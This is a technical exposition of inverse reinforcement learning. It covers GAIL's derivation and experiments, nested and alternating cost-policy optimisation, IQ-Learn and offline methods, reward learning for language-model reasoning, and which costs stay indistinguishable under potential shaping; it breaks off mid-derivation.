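Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows almost any cost, as exact matching does, but tolerates finite data. Their adversarial regulariser requires every cost to be negative and charges

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,g(c(s,a)), \qquad g(x) = -x-\log(1-e^x).$$

The function g is smallest at x = −log 2, where it equals 1.386, and grows without limit as x approaches zero or minus infinity. The penalty averages g over the expert's actions, so it does not penalise the costs of actions the expert never takes.

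We can find the conjugate one entry at a time. The part of the objective that involves c(s,a) is

$$(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)\,c - \rho_E\,g(c) = \rho_\pi\,c + \rho_E\log(1-e^{c}).$$

Now write D = e^c, which lies between 0 and 1 because c is negative. The expression becomes ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D). This is the score of a classifier that sees a state and action and gives the probability D that they came from the learner and not the expert. Choosing the cost therefore means training a classifier, and the cost is its log output. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best classifier,

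$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)}.$$

Substituting this back gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies. This divergence is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the learner's and the expert's occupancies from their average, and it is zero only when the two occupancies are equal. Other classification losses give other divergences by the same substitution.

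The resulting method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is named after generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. GAIL uses log D as the cost and alternates between small updates to the classifier and to the policy, so it never solves a full planning problem for a fixed cost.

Ho and Ermon put an adjustable weight λ on the entropy term and say that the method can imitate an expert exactly, which is true for λ = 0. With a positive weight, the learner matches the expert less closely and acts more randomly. For λ = 1 and the expert that never slips, the best learner in the two-state world stays in A on 30% of its visits and leaves B on 24%. The deterministic expert is again a problem for the theory, because the best cost for each slip is exactly zero and the penalty allows only negative costs.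 The fit can therefore approach the maximum but not reach it.

### The experiments of 2016

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning on the true cost function, recorded trajectories of about 50 steps, and gave the learners between 1 and 25 of them (80 to 240 for the humanoid). They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the expert's actions, and with two apprenticeship methods that use the feature classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire.

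In Ho and Ermon's table, GAIL beat the baselines on the three small classic tasks with a few exceptions, although they write that it always did. The differences in those exceptions are small. On mountain car with four trajectories, for example, feature matching scored −99.3 and GAIL −101.4.

The methods differed more on the larger tasks. Except on Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. With four trajectories on the HalfCheetah running task, GAIL scored 4,516 against the expert's 4,463, while cloning did worse than a random policy. On the humanoid task, GAIL matched the expert with 80 trajectories, while cloning stayed below 60% of the expert's performance even with 240. Both apprenticeship methods did worse than a random policy on the four-legged Ant.

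On Reacher, by contrast, cloning matched or beat GAIL. With four trajectories, cloning scored −11.0, while GAIL scored −67.2, worse than a random policy's −43.2. Adding an entropy term with weight 0.001 improved GAIL's score to −32.4. The two methods were about level with 11 trajectories, and cloning was ahead again with 18. Ho and Ermon used no entropy term on the other eight tasks, although they include one throughout their derivation.

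GAIL needs few expert demonstrations but many steps in the simulator. Four trajectories contain about 200 steps of expert data, but training on HalfCheetah used 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 25 million simulator steps. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what it took to train the expert from the true cost. Cloning needs no simulator. For the larger tasks, the reported spread is across 50 test runs and apparently not across repeated training runs, and one reviewer asked in a published review how stable the method was under different starting weights. The theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, while most of these tasks are continuous.

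GAIL was still a common baseline years later. Gui and Doshi (2023) used it as one of five in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but criticised methods such as GAIL because they often do not explicitly learn the reward. The 2016 experiments cannot settle whether this criticism is right, because they scored every learner by its behaviour under the true cost and never compared the learned cost with the true one.

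### The cost that remains after a perfect match

If the learner's occupancy equals the expert's, the best classifier outputs ½ for every state-action pair they visit, so the cost is log ½, or −0.693, everywhere. A constant cost makes all policies equally good, so an agent trained from scratch on the final classifier would learn nothing about the task.

The table gives the best classifier's outputs in the two-state world when the expert is the noisy one and the learner slips at different rates. A higher output means a higher cost.

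| Learner | A stay | A move | B stay | B move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Slips 20% of the time | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Slips 10% of the time, like the expert | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slips 5% of the time | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The classifier's cost looks sensible when the learner is poor, because it is high for staying in A and leaving B. If the learner makes these mistakes less often than the expert, the classifier gives them a lower cost than the right actions. The cost always describes the current difference between learner and expert, so saving an earlier classifier would not give a stable answer either.

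This is also a defect of the objective, so better optimisation would not fix it. With λ = 0, the penalised problem is to maximise F(c) − ψ_GA(c), where F is the separation objective. The constant cost −log 2 gives F its maximum of zero and minimises every term of the penalty. It is therefore a solution for every expert in every environment, and we could write it down before seeing any demonstrations. This is consistent with the theorem, whose last step needs strictly concave entropy to ensure that the planning problem for the fitted cost has only one solution. Without entropy, the expert's policy is one of many that are optimal under a constant cost. GAIL finds the expert's policy through the sequence of changing costs, and the final cost contains no information about which policy that is.

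In principle, a positive λ changes this conclusion, because the learner then falls slightly short of matching the expert, and the shortfall encodes a cost. For the noisy expert and a small λ, subtracting log ½ from the classifier's log output and dividing by λ gives approximately (1.98, −0.04, −0.40, 1.61). The noisy expert is soft-optimal for exactly this cost, which is −log π_E with potential shaping added. But at λ = 0.001, the best setting on Reacher with four trajectories, the four classifier outputs would be 0.5010, 0.5000, 0.4998 and 0.5008. Estimating one such probability with a standard error of 0.001 takes 250,000 observations of that state and action. A neural network trained on a few hundred expert steps could not resolve differences this small.

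In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) give reasons both for and against calling GAIL a form of IRL. They argue that GAIL trains its policy on a cost learned through maximum entropy IRL, but that this cost stays implicit in the classifier and "cannot be recovered". Ho and Ermon suggest viewing IRL as a procedure that tries to produce a policy matching the expert's occupancy, a definition that GAIL meets. The older definition requires a cost that accounts for the expert's behaviour, which GAIL without entropy fails to provide when its policy imitates the expert best.

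Finn and colleagues propose a classifier that keeps the cost. The learner's policy is known, so the probability q(τ) that it assigns to a trajectory τ need not be learned. They build it into the classifier, which in GAIL's convention outputs

$$D(\tau) = \frac{q(\tau)}{q(\tau)+\tfrac1Z e^{-c(\tau)}},$$

where c(τ) is the trajectory's total cost and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At a perfect match the output is still 1/2, but now this requires e^{−c(τ)}/Z = q(τ), so the cost must equal −log q(τ) up to a constant. The classifier can be completely unsure while the cost inside it still ranks trajectories. Adversarial IRL uses a similar construction for single actions, in one version with a cost that depends only on the state.

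Keeping a cost in this way does not identify the expert's own cost. In a deterministic environment, −log q(τ) is the sum of −log π_E(a|s) along the trajectory, so the simplest per-step cost is −log π_E(a|s), which again restates the policy.

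## Solving a planning problem inside a cost-fitting problem

To score a single cost under any of these objectives, we have to find the best policy for it, so fitting a cost means solving one planning problem after another. For the entropy objective G, the basic algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with some cost function, for example zero everywhere.
2. Solve the inner problem by finding the soft-optimal policy for the current cost.
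3. Compute that policy's occupancy ρ_π, either from the flow constraints or by running the policy and counting.
4. Add η(ρ_π − ρ_E) to the cost, where η is a step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the two occupancies agree closely enough.

Gleave and Toyer call this procedure dual ascent. It solves for the policy exactly, then takes a single gradient step on the cost. If the cost is a neural network with parameters θ, step 4 uses the learner's expected discounted total of ∇_θ c minus the expert's.

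### Why the gradient is so simple

Changing the cost also changes the best policy and its occupancy. By the envelope theorem, the update in step 4 can use ρ_π − ρ_E without a term for this change.

Write G(c) as the minimum of c·ρ − H(ρ) over feasible occupancies, minus c·ρ_E. Let ρ be the best occupancy for the cost c, and ρ′ the best one after the cost changes to c + δ. The learner could keep using ρ after the change, and could have used ρ′ before it. Neither choice can beat the minimum, so

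$$\delta\cdot(\rho'-\rho_E)\ \le\ G(c+\delta)-G(c)\ \le\ \delta\cdot(\rho-\rho_E).$$

With entropy, the best occupancy is unique and changes continuously with the cost. As δ shrinks, ρ′ approaches ρ and the two bounds converge, so the gradient is ρ − ρ_E. Without entropy, several policies may tie for best, but the upper bound holds for each of them, so the subgradient method of maximum margin planning can use any one.

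Most problems with one optimisation inside another are harder. In a general bilevel problem, the inner problem chooses θ to minimise g(x, θ), and the outer problem chooses x to minimise some other function φ(x, θ) at the inner solution. The derivative of the outer objective is then

$$\nabla_x\phi - \nabla^2_{x\theta}\,g\,\left[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\,g\right]^{-1}\nabla_\theta\phi.$$

The second term measures how the inner solution changes. It contains the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a policy with a million parameters, this matrix has a trillion entries. In a max-min problem, the inner and outer objectives depend on the policy in the same way, so ∇_θφ is zero at the inner solution and so is the second term.

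Whether IRL is a true bilevel problem depends on the outer objective. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes IRL as choosing a reward to minimise any loss between that reward's optimal policy and the demonstrations. This version generally needs the second term and a rule for choosing between policies when several are optimal. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, use the discounted likelihood as the loss and prove that its gradient is the difference between the expert's and the learner's totals. This works because the likelihood equals G when the data follow the environment's transition probabilities. The simple gradient may be wrong with a different loss or records that stop early.

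*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem that needs the second term. In one example, a robot opens doors in a maze for a person whose destination it does not know. The robot's behaviour affects what the person does, and therefore the demonstrations. The lower level fits the person's reward by maximum likelihood, using the usual difference of totals as the gradient. The upper level evaluates the resulting joint behaviour by the robot's own reward. Because this is a different objective, its gradient includes an inverse Hessian. Mao and colleagues estimate the second derivatives by perturbing all the parameters at once in a random direction, which makes the computation grow linearly with trajectory length instead of quadratically. They prove convergence at a rate of 1/√K after K outer steps.

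Entropy also helps with true bilevel problems. The log-probability of an action is V(s) − Q(s,a), so its derivative is the difference between two expected totals of ∇_θ c, one starting from the state and the other from the state and action. A learner can estimate both by following the policy, without a Hessian. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, apply this to problems such as learning from human preferences, where the policy generates the behaviour that people compare. They show that the number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier result. The policy class must come close to representing every softmax policy, and any shortfall leaves an error in the gradient that more samples do not remove.

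### Fitting the noisy expert step by step

In the two-state world, the learner's occupancy under the zero cost is (0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25), and the noisy expert's is (0.11, 0.99, 0.81, 0.09). The first gradient is therefore

$$(0.64,\ -0.24,\ -0.56,\ 0.16).$$

The costs of staying in A and leaving B rise, and the costs of the other two actions fall. The table shows the subsequent iterations, each with a step size of 1 and an exact solution to the inner problem.

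| Steps taken | Cost | Slips in A | Slips in B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% | −1.386 |
| 1 | (0.64, −0.24, −0.56, 0.16) | 25.7% | 28.9% | −0.831 |
| 2 | (0.86, −0.29, −0.85, 0.28) | 19.4% | 19.6% | −0.717 |
| 3 | (0.98, −0.31, −1.01, 0.35) | 16.3% | 15.4% | −0.680 |
| 5 | (1.11, −0.35, −1.17, 0.41) | 13.4% | 12.0% | −0.658 |
| Limit | (1.32, −0.44, −1.32, 0.44) | 10% | 10% | −0.650 |

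The first step achieves three quarters of the possible improvement in G, but near the limit each step removes only about 15% of the remaining error in the cost. Getting the third decimal right takes about forty steps, and each step requires solving its own planning problem.

The limit differs from the solution −log π_E, which is (2.303, 0.105, 0.105, 2.303), only by potential shaping. Every update is a difference between two feasible occupancies, and potential shaping affects all feasible occupancies equally, so no update can add or remove shaping. Starting from zero therefore gives the equivalent cost with the smallest sum of squares, while another starting cost would generally give a different equivalent cost. So the starting point can determine whether a fitted cost makes B look like a good place to be, but it doesn't affect how well the cost fits.

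### What the inner problem costs

With known transition probabilities, the usual way to solve the inner problem is to apply the soft Bellman equation repeatedly. Kang proves that each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At that rate, reducing the error a thousandfold takes 10 sweeps at γ = 1/2, but 688 at γ = 0.99 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999. Starting each solution from the previous one helps because the cost changes only a little between outer steps.

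Economists used the same nested structure long before most of the machine-learning work. Rust's 1987 nested fixed-point algorithm, which he used to study when a bus company replaced its engines, solves the soft Bellman equation for each trial set of parameters, then adjusts the parameters to raise the likelihood. If the inner solution is accurate, the algorithm computes the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate, so the usual statistical theory applies. However, it requires the transition probabilities and a sweep over every state. Ten variables with ten values each produce ten billion states, and Kang lists dimensionality among the limits of the classical methods.

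Solving the inner problem approximately affects the learned cost as well as the policy. If the solver returns a policy π̂ instead of the soft-optimal π, the gradient is wrong by ρ_π̂ − ρ_π, and averaging over more trajectories does not reduce this error.

Suppose the solver in the two-state world makes only one sweep, starting from V = 0. Its policy is then a softmax of the immediate costs and ignores later ones. The outer loop still matches the two occupancies exactly, but it stops at (1.65, −0.55, −1.65, 0.55), where every entry is 25% too large in magnitude. An agent that planned properly under this cost would slip 6% of the time instead of 10%. The fit to the demonstrations would not reveal this error, because the inaccurate solver reproduces the expert exactly.

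Solving the inner problem poorly can also make a bad cost look good. The objective contains a minimum over policies, so a solver that misses the minimum gives the cost too high a score. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a branching tree in which the expert always goes left. A reward function can favour the expert's final position and one other, chosen at random. To discover the second rewarded position, the learner has to search the tree, whose size grows exponentially with its depth.

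Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can happen to standard IRL in general. When the learner can only explore by acting, there are problems where it needs on the order of |A|^T interactions to bring its reward within half the maximum achievable reward of the expert's, for |A| actions and T time steps. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about a million interactions. They point out that standard IRL is an odd way to solve an imitation problem, because it replaces a fairly easy task with a series of hard ones.

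### Sampling instead of planning

One way around the inner problem is to estimate its result from samples. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, use the path version of the entropy model, in which a trajectory has probability e^{−c(τ)}/Z. The constant Z adds up e^{−c(τ)} over all possible trajectories, so it contains all the difficulty of planning. Importance sampling estimates it from M trajectories drawn from some other distribution q:

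$$Z \approx \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \frac{e^{-c(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

The same weights give the gradient. The update raises the cost along the weighted samples and lowers it along the demonstrations.

The estimate is accurate only if q often produces the trajectories that contribute most to it. Suppose we sample from the policy that chooses at random in the two-state world, while the current cost implies the noisy expert's behaviour. For trajectories of 10 steps, a few samples get most of the weight, and 1,000 samples are about as informative as 7 drawn from the distribution the cost implies. For trajectories of 20 steps, 1,000 samples are less informative than a single one drawn from that distribution.

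Finn and colleagues therefore keep improving q. In each round, they run the current controller, update the cost using all the samples so far, and then improve the controller by a limited amount under the new cost. The cost update happens inside a policy search instead of the other way round, and the same robot trials are used to fit the cost and improve the controller. The method does not need a model of the dynamics in advance. They used it to teach a real robot to place a dish in a rack.

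With small batches, they had to add the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories, because otherwise the objective often became unbounded. If a demonstration is missing from the samples, an optimiser can keep lowering its cost without changing the estimate of Z. Once the demonstration is among the samples, lowering its cost also raises the estimated Z, and the two effects offset each other. But the demonstration's importance weight depends on its probability under the expert's distribution, which is unknown, so they have to fit a distribution to approximate it.

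The importance weights make the estimate of Z consistent, so it approaches the true value as the number of samples grows, but they do not guarantee a good cost outside the region that the controller explored. Finn and colleagues suggest that when a task is too complex for a few demonstrations to yield a good global cost, users can keep the learned policy instead of the cost.

Like the 2008 path model, this one favours risky actions when transitions are random.

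### Updating the policy and the cost together

Most later methods do not fully solve the inner planning problem before changing the cost. GAIL, for example, alternates small updates to the policy and the cost. Each step then takes much less computation, but the cost is updated using a policy that has not caught up with the previous cost changes. Without an entropy term or a penalty, the objective is linear in the cost and linear in the occupancy, and small alternating steps can circle the solution without reaching it.

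Zeng and colleagues give conditions under which alternating between policy and cost updates works. At each step, their algorithm evaluates the current policy, replaces it with a softmax of the resulting Q values, and samples one trajectory from the expert and one from the learner. It then moves the cost parameters along the difference between the sums of ∇_θ c over the two trajectories. For a fixed cost, each policy update shrinks the error by a constant factor, so the policy can stay close to the optimum for the current cost if the cost parameters change slowly enough.

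In the two-state world, a single round of policy improvement nearly matches the exact solution, even with a large step. After the first cost update in the table, one round starting from the random policy gives slip rates of 25.4% in A and 28.5% in B, compared with 25.7% and 28.9% for the exact solution.

The proof follows the error e_k in the policy's Q values, which satisfies

$$e_k \le \gamma\,e_{k-1} + 2L\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\rVert,$$

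where L bounds how fast the Q values change with the cost parameters. If the parameters move by at most d per step, the error settles below 2Ld/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 200Ld, so long-horizon problems need small cost steps. Zeng and colleagues set the step size in proportion to 1/√K, for K steps in total, and prove that the average squared gradient then falls at the rate 1/√K.

When the cost is linear in known features, the objective is concave, so a point with zero gradient is a global solution. When the cost is a neural network, the 2022 theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point, which need not be the best fit. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the analysis to global optimality for neural-network rewards, but only for sufficiently wide networks. It leaves networks of ordinary finite width to future work.

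The 2022 proof also assumes exact policy evaluation and an environment in which every policy eventually visits every state and doesn't settle into a fixed cycle. Taken literally, the second assumption fails in the two-state world, where one policy stays in A forever and another alternates between the states. Softmax policies with finite costs do neither. Assuming exact evaluation is a bigger departure from practice, since the experiments use a few approximate updates instead.

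In those experiments, the learners received one expert trajectory for each of five simulated robot tasks. Zeng and colleagues tested one version whose reward depends only on the state and another whose reward also depends on the action. Scores are total rewards averaged over six training runs. The baseline f-IRL also alternates its updates but has no convergence guarantee. IQ-Learn removes the inner problem.

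| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | State-only reward | State-action reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

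The better of the two new versions has the highest score among the learners on every task, but neither version beats all the baselines by itself. Except on Ant, the lead over f-IRL is less than 3%. The main contribution is therefore the guarantee, since a method without one did almost as well. (For Ant and Humanoid, Zeng and colleagues took the IQ-Learn scores from its original paper because their own runs could not match them.)

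### Starting the learner where the expert has been

The demonstrations show which states are worth exploring, so the learner doesn't need the exponential search. Swamy and colleagues start the learner from states that the expert visited. One of their algorithms works backwards in time. It first learns what to do at the last step, starting from states the expert reached at that step, then learns the step before, and so on. A second algorithm trains a single policy by starting the learner at a random point in a demonstration, trying a random action, and following the current policy to the end.

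Both need a number of interactions per round that grows as T³|A|²/ε² rather than exponentially in T, where ε is the allowed training error. However, mistakes can compound. In the worst case, a policy with average training error ε falls short of the expert by εT², because an early mistake may take it to states where it never trained. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100 steps, that gap is 100, which is the maximum total reward when each step gives at most 1. The bound for ordinary IRL is εT, which would be 1 here.

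To balance the two, Swamy and colleagues start each run from an expert state with probability α and from the usual starting state otherwise. They tested this method on three simulated walking tasks and two mazes, with 25 demonstrations for each walking task. It learned faster than a strengthened version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. Starting half of the runs from expert states worked best for walking, while starting all runs from expert states worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder. The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

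*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) uses the same information with less computation by adding the expert's transitions to the stored experience from which the learner updates its policy. The learner can then learn about valuable states without reaching them first. The paper reports much faster recovery of expert performance on simulated robot tasks, but leaves a stronger theoretical basis to future work.

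These methods require less of the inner problem. Swamy and colleagues show that, for imitation, the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each cost in the sequence, even if some very different policy would do better. The final cost should be treated with more caution than the policy, because a learner kept near the states the expert visits may never discover that this cost favours a policy that goes elsewhere.

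### Choosing the answer before the question

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the inner problem by searching over Q-functions instead of costs. Any list of Q values determines V and the softmax policy, and rearranging the definition of Q gives the cost for which those values are correct:

$$c(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

In the two-state world, if Q = (3.303, 1.105, 0.105, 2.303), then V(A) = 1, V(B) = 0, and the policy picks the wrong action 10% of the time in each state, like the noisy expert. The formula gives the cost (2.803, 1.105, 0.105, 1.803), and the policy is soft-optimal for that cost, so we have found both without any planning.

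Garg and colleagues rewrite the penalised IRL objective in terms of the Q-function alone. They prove that the new objective is concave in Q and has the same saddle point as the original when states and actions are finite and the penalty averages a convex function of the reward over the expert's actions. A single gradient ascent on Q therefore replaces the minimax optimisation over cost and policy. They report that on Atari games their method matches or beats earlier ones with about a third as many environment steps.

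The drawback appears when we want to use the cost elsewhere. The formula subtracts the expected value of the next state, so an error in Q or in the estimated transitions becomes an error in the cost. Swamy and colleagues object that this approach has to learn about the dynamics only to filter them out again.

Random transitions cause a further problem if the learner sees only one next state for each action. The square of Q − γV(s′), averaged over next states, is the squared cost plus γ² times the variance of V(s′). A squared penalty computed this way therefore also penalizes actions whose next states vary in value. Kang proves that squared errors in the soft Bellman equation have the same bias.

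Garg and colleagues found a high correlation between the learned and true rewards in the environments where they trained. Zeng and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they learned rewards from a four-legged robot and used them to train one with disabled legs. The disabled robot scored −1 with the IQ-Learn reward, 188 with Zeng and colleagues' state-only reward and 320 with the true reward. The two results are compatible because a reward can correlate with the true one over the states that a policy visits and still contain features of the dynamics that mislead a learner with a different body. The comparison also favours the state-only reward by design, since a reward that depends only on the state cannot simply encode which actions the expert takes.

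### Recorded data only

Apart from Rust's, the methods so far mostly let the learner act in the environment while the cost changes. Offline IRL has only a fixed set of records, so solving the inner problem can produce a policy that relies on errors about unrecorded actions. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) describes an earlier offline method that deals with this by fitting a model of the environment, penalising actions whose predicted results are uncertain, and then solving the bilevel problem inside the model.

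Park's own method uses no environment model or explicit policy. For a fixed reward, the inner problem is to learn Q values with a penalty that lowers the value of actions missing from the data. The outer problem should then raise the likelihood of the expert's actions. But that likelihood depends only on Q, so its gradient with respect to the reward is zero when Q is held fixed. Park instead fits the reward by regression to Q(s,a) minus the discounted soft value of the next state, which is the IQ-Learn formula written in terms of rewards.

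Without the penalty, this regression would add no information to the reward, because a Q-function that solved the inner problem exactly would reproduce the reward it was computed from. The information about behaviour comes from the penalty, which is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions under the softmax policy. In effect, the method fits Q to the recorded actions and then finds a reward that matches Q.

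Park proves convergence to a unique solution by assuming that the combined update is a contraction, meaning that each round brings any two rewards closer together. This is a demanding assumption, because Q values can change by up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much as the reward, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. The theorem also describes an outer step that maximises the likelihood for a fixed Q. Park replaced this step with regression because it had no gradient, so the proof does not establish that the regression version converges. Park reports better results than three baselines on simulated robot tasks, which support the method more strongly than the theorem does.

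### When the inner problem is fine-tuning a language model

For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model. Solving the inner problem means fine-tuning the model by reinforcement learning, which takes far too much computation to finish for every trial reward.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) compares this form of IRL with supervised fine-tuning, which is the usual way to train on demonstrations and raises the probability of the expert's tokens. Both have the same likelihood objective, but IRL also requires the policy to be optimal for some reward model. The paper recommends alternating between reward and policy updates. The optimality requirement has no effect if the reward model can represent any function, since every softmax policy π is soft-optimal for the cost −log π. Any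 benefit of IRL over supervised fine-tuning must therefore come from limits on the reward model or from training on text that the language model itself produces.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the alternating approach on reasoning problems. They use the separation objective, written in terms of rewards, and assign a reward to each token of a worked solution. They train a classifier, called the critic, to recognise good reasoning and turn its output into a reward. They then update the language model with GRPO, which scores each sampled solution relative to others for the same question. They train the critic alone for 250 steps before alternating between critic and language model updates.

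A critic that only had to separate expert text from model text could succeed by recognising the writing style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore include the model's own solutions among the good examples when their final answers match the expert's. The bad examples are model solutions with different final answers and expert solutions with errors inserted.

They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions (MedReason) and a broad set of academic questions (MMLU-Pro). For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, they compared supervised fine-tuning against IRL with rewards given at the last token, every 15 tokens, or every token. The best version of IRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine.

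The largest gains were in mathematics. With a reward at the last token, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of the held-out GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.4% with a reward at every token. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 43.3% with the last-token reward.

The count of seven wins favors IRL because it uses the best of three versions for each combination. Some wins are also small. On MedReason, Qwen3-4B improved from 67.4% to 69.2%, and the 69.2% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

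The answer matching makes it harder to tell how much of the gains come from IRL. Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as needing no external verifier, and it needs none beyond the demonstrations. But when the expert's answers are correct, any answer that matches them is also correct, so the critic learns from labels that closely resemble those of an answer checker. The success of the last-token reward fits this explanation, since that reward scores a solution only once it is complete.

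The learned reward was also useful after training. When a model produced 16 solutions to each question and the critic chose one, accuracy rose by up to 17.4 percentage points. The critic could also locate the first wrong step in a solution, with up to 86.1% accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't produce a separate reward that could be used for either task.

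## Which costs remain indistinguishable, and what tells them apart

A learned cost is reliable for scoring new behaviour or training another agent only if it agrees closely enough with the expert's own cost. Even with unlimited data and a perfect solver, some disagreement would remain. If we know the environment and a soft-optimal expert's policy exactly, we can write down every cost function that fits that policy.

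### Every cost that fits a soft-optimal expert

Let π_E take every action with positive probability. It is soft-optimal for a cost c if and only if there is some function V of the state for which

$$c(s,a) = -\log\pi_E(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Cao and colleagues give this characterisation for a fixed environment. Kang traces the equivalent result in economics to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

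The "only if" part is a rearrangement of the softmax formula, log π_E(a|s) = V(s) − Q(s,a), where V is the soft value function for c.

For the "if" part, choose any V, define c by the formula, and let Q(s,a) = V(s) − log π_E(a|s). Then Q equals c plus the discounted expected V at the next state. The expert's action probabilities sum to 1, so summing e^{−Q(s,a)} over actions gives e^{−V(s)}, and V satisfies the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so V is the soft value function for c, and the soft-optimal policy e^{V−Q} is π_E.

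Setting V = 0 gives −log π_E, the solution that restates the policy. Every other V fits equally well, which leaves one free number per state. If two costs c and c′ both fit, and Φ is the difference between their value functions, then

$$c'(s,a) - c(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s').$$

Potential shaping adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] to the cost of taking action a in state s. Over a trajectory, the discounted additions have the same expected sum as Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …, where everything cancels except Φ(s₀). Every policy's expected total cost therefore changes by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states. A constant Φ adds a constant to the cost.

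With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2 in the two-state world, shaping turns the cost (1, 1, 0, 1) into (1, 2, −1, −1). Every policy's total cost stays the same because the agent starts in A, where Φ is zero. Shaping adds 1 to the cost of entering B, then subtracts 1 for each step the agent stays there.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) finds the same ambiguity for an expert that applies a softmax to ordinary Q values instead of soft ones. If we observe trajectories rather than the policy, we also learn nothing about states that the expert never visits. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with some probability, so it misses only the states that no policy could reach.

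In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the identification results to continuous states and actions, for tasks that last a fixed number of steps. They also note that the curvature of the IRL objective shows which parts of the cost the data can determine. In the two-state world, the entropy objective is completely flat in the direction (0, 1, −1, −2), which leads from the original cost to the shaped one.

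### What an exactly optimal expert leaves open

We learn much less about the cost from an exactly optimal expert. The formula for the costs that fit this expert has a slack w(s,a) in place of −log π_E(a|s). We can compute −log π_E(a|s) from the policy, but we can tell only whether each slack is zero or positive. Skalse and colleagues prove this for an expert that takes every optimal action with positive probability.

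The extra ambiguity includes the scale of the costs, but we can also change each slack separately. Under (1, 1, 0, 1), the slacks of staying in A and leaving B are 1/2 and 3/2. Changing them to 50 and 0.01, with the same V, gives the cost (50.5, 1, 0, −0.49). An agent with this cost would strongly prefer leaving A to staying there, but only slightly prefer staying in B to leaving. Its optimal behaviour would be the same as before.

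Even more cost functions fit an optimal expert when there are states it could reach but never visits. Suppose an expert stays in A forever at a cost of 1 per step. B could still have a much lower cost, such as −10 per step, as long as leaving A costs at least 12. Skalse and colleagues point out that the cost in unvisited states is effectively unconstrained, because the cost of getting there can offset it.

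### The same costs when the door sticks

None of this matters if we only want to reproduce the expert's behaviour where we saw it. To see when it does matter, suppose that moving out of A now succeeds only one time in five and otherwise leaves the agent in A. An agent that keeps trying until it reaches B, and then stays there, has a total cost V(A) that satisfies

$$V(A) = 1 + \tfrac12\left(0.8\,V(A) + 0.2\cdot 0\right)$$

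under the original cost (1, 1, 0, 1). The solution is 5/3, so trying is better than staying in A, which costs 2. Under the shaped cost (1, 2, −1, −1), staying in B forever is worth −2, and the equation becomes

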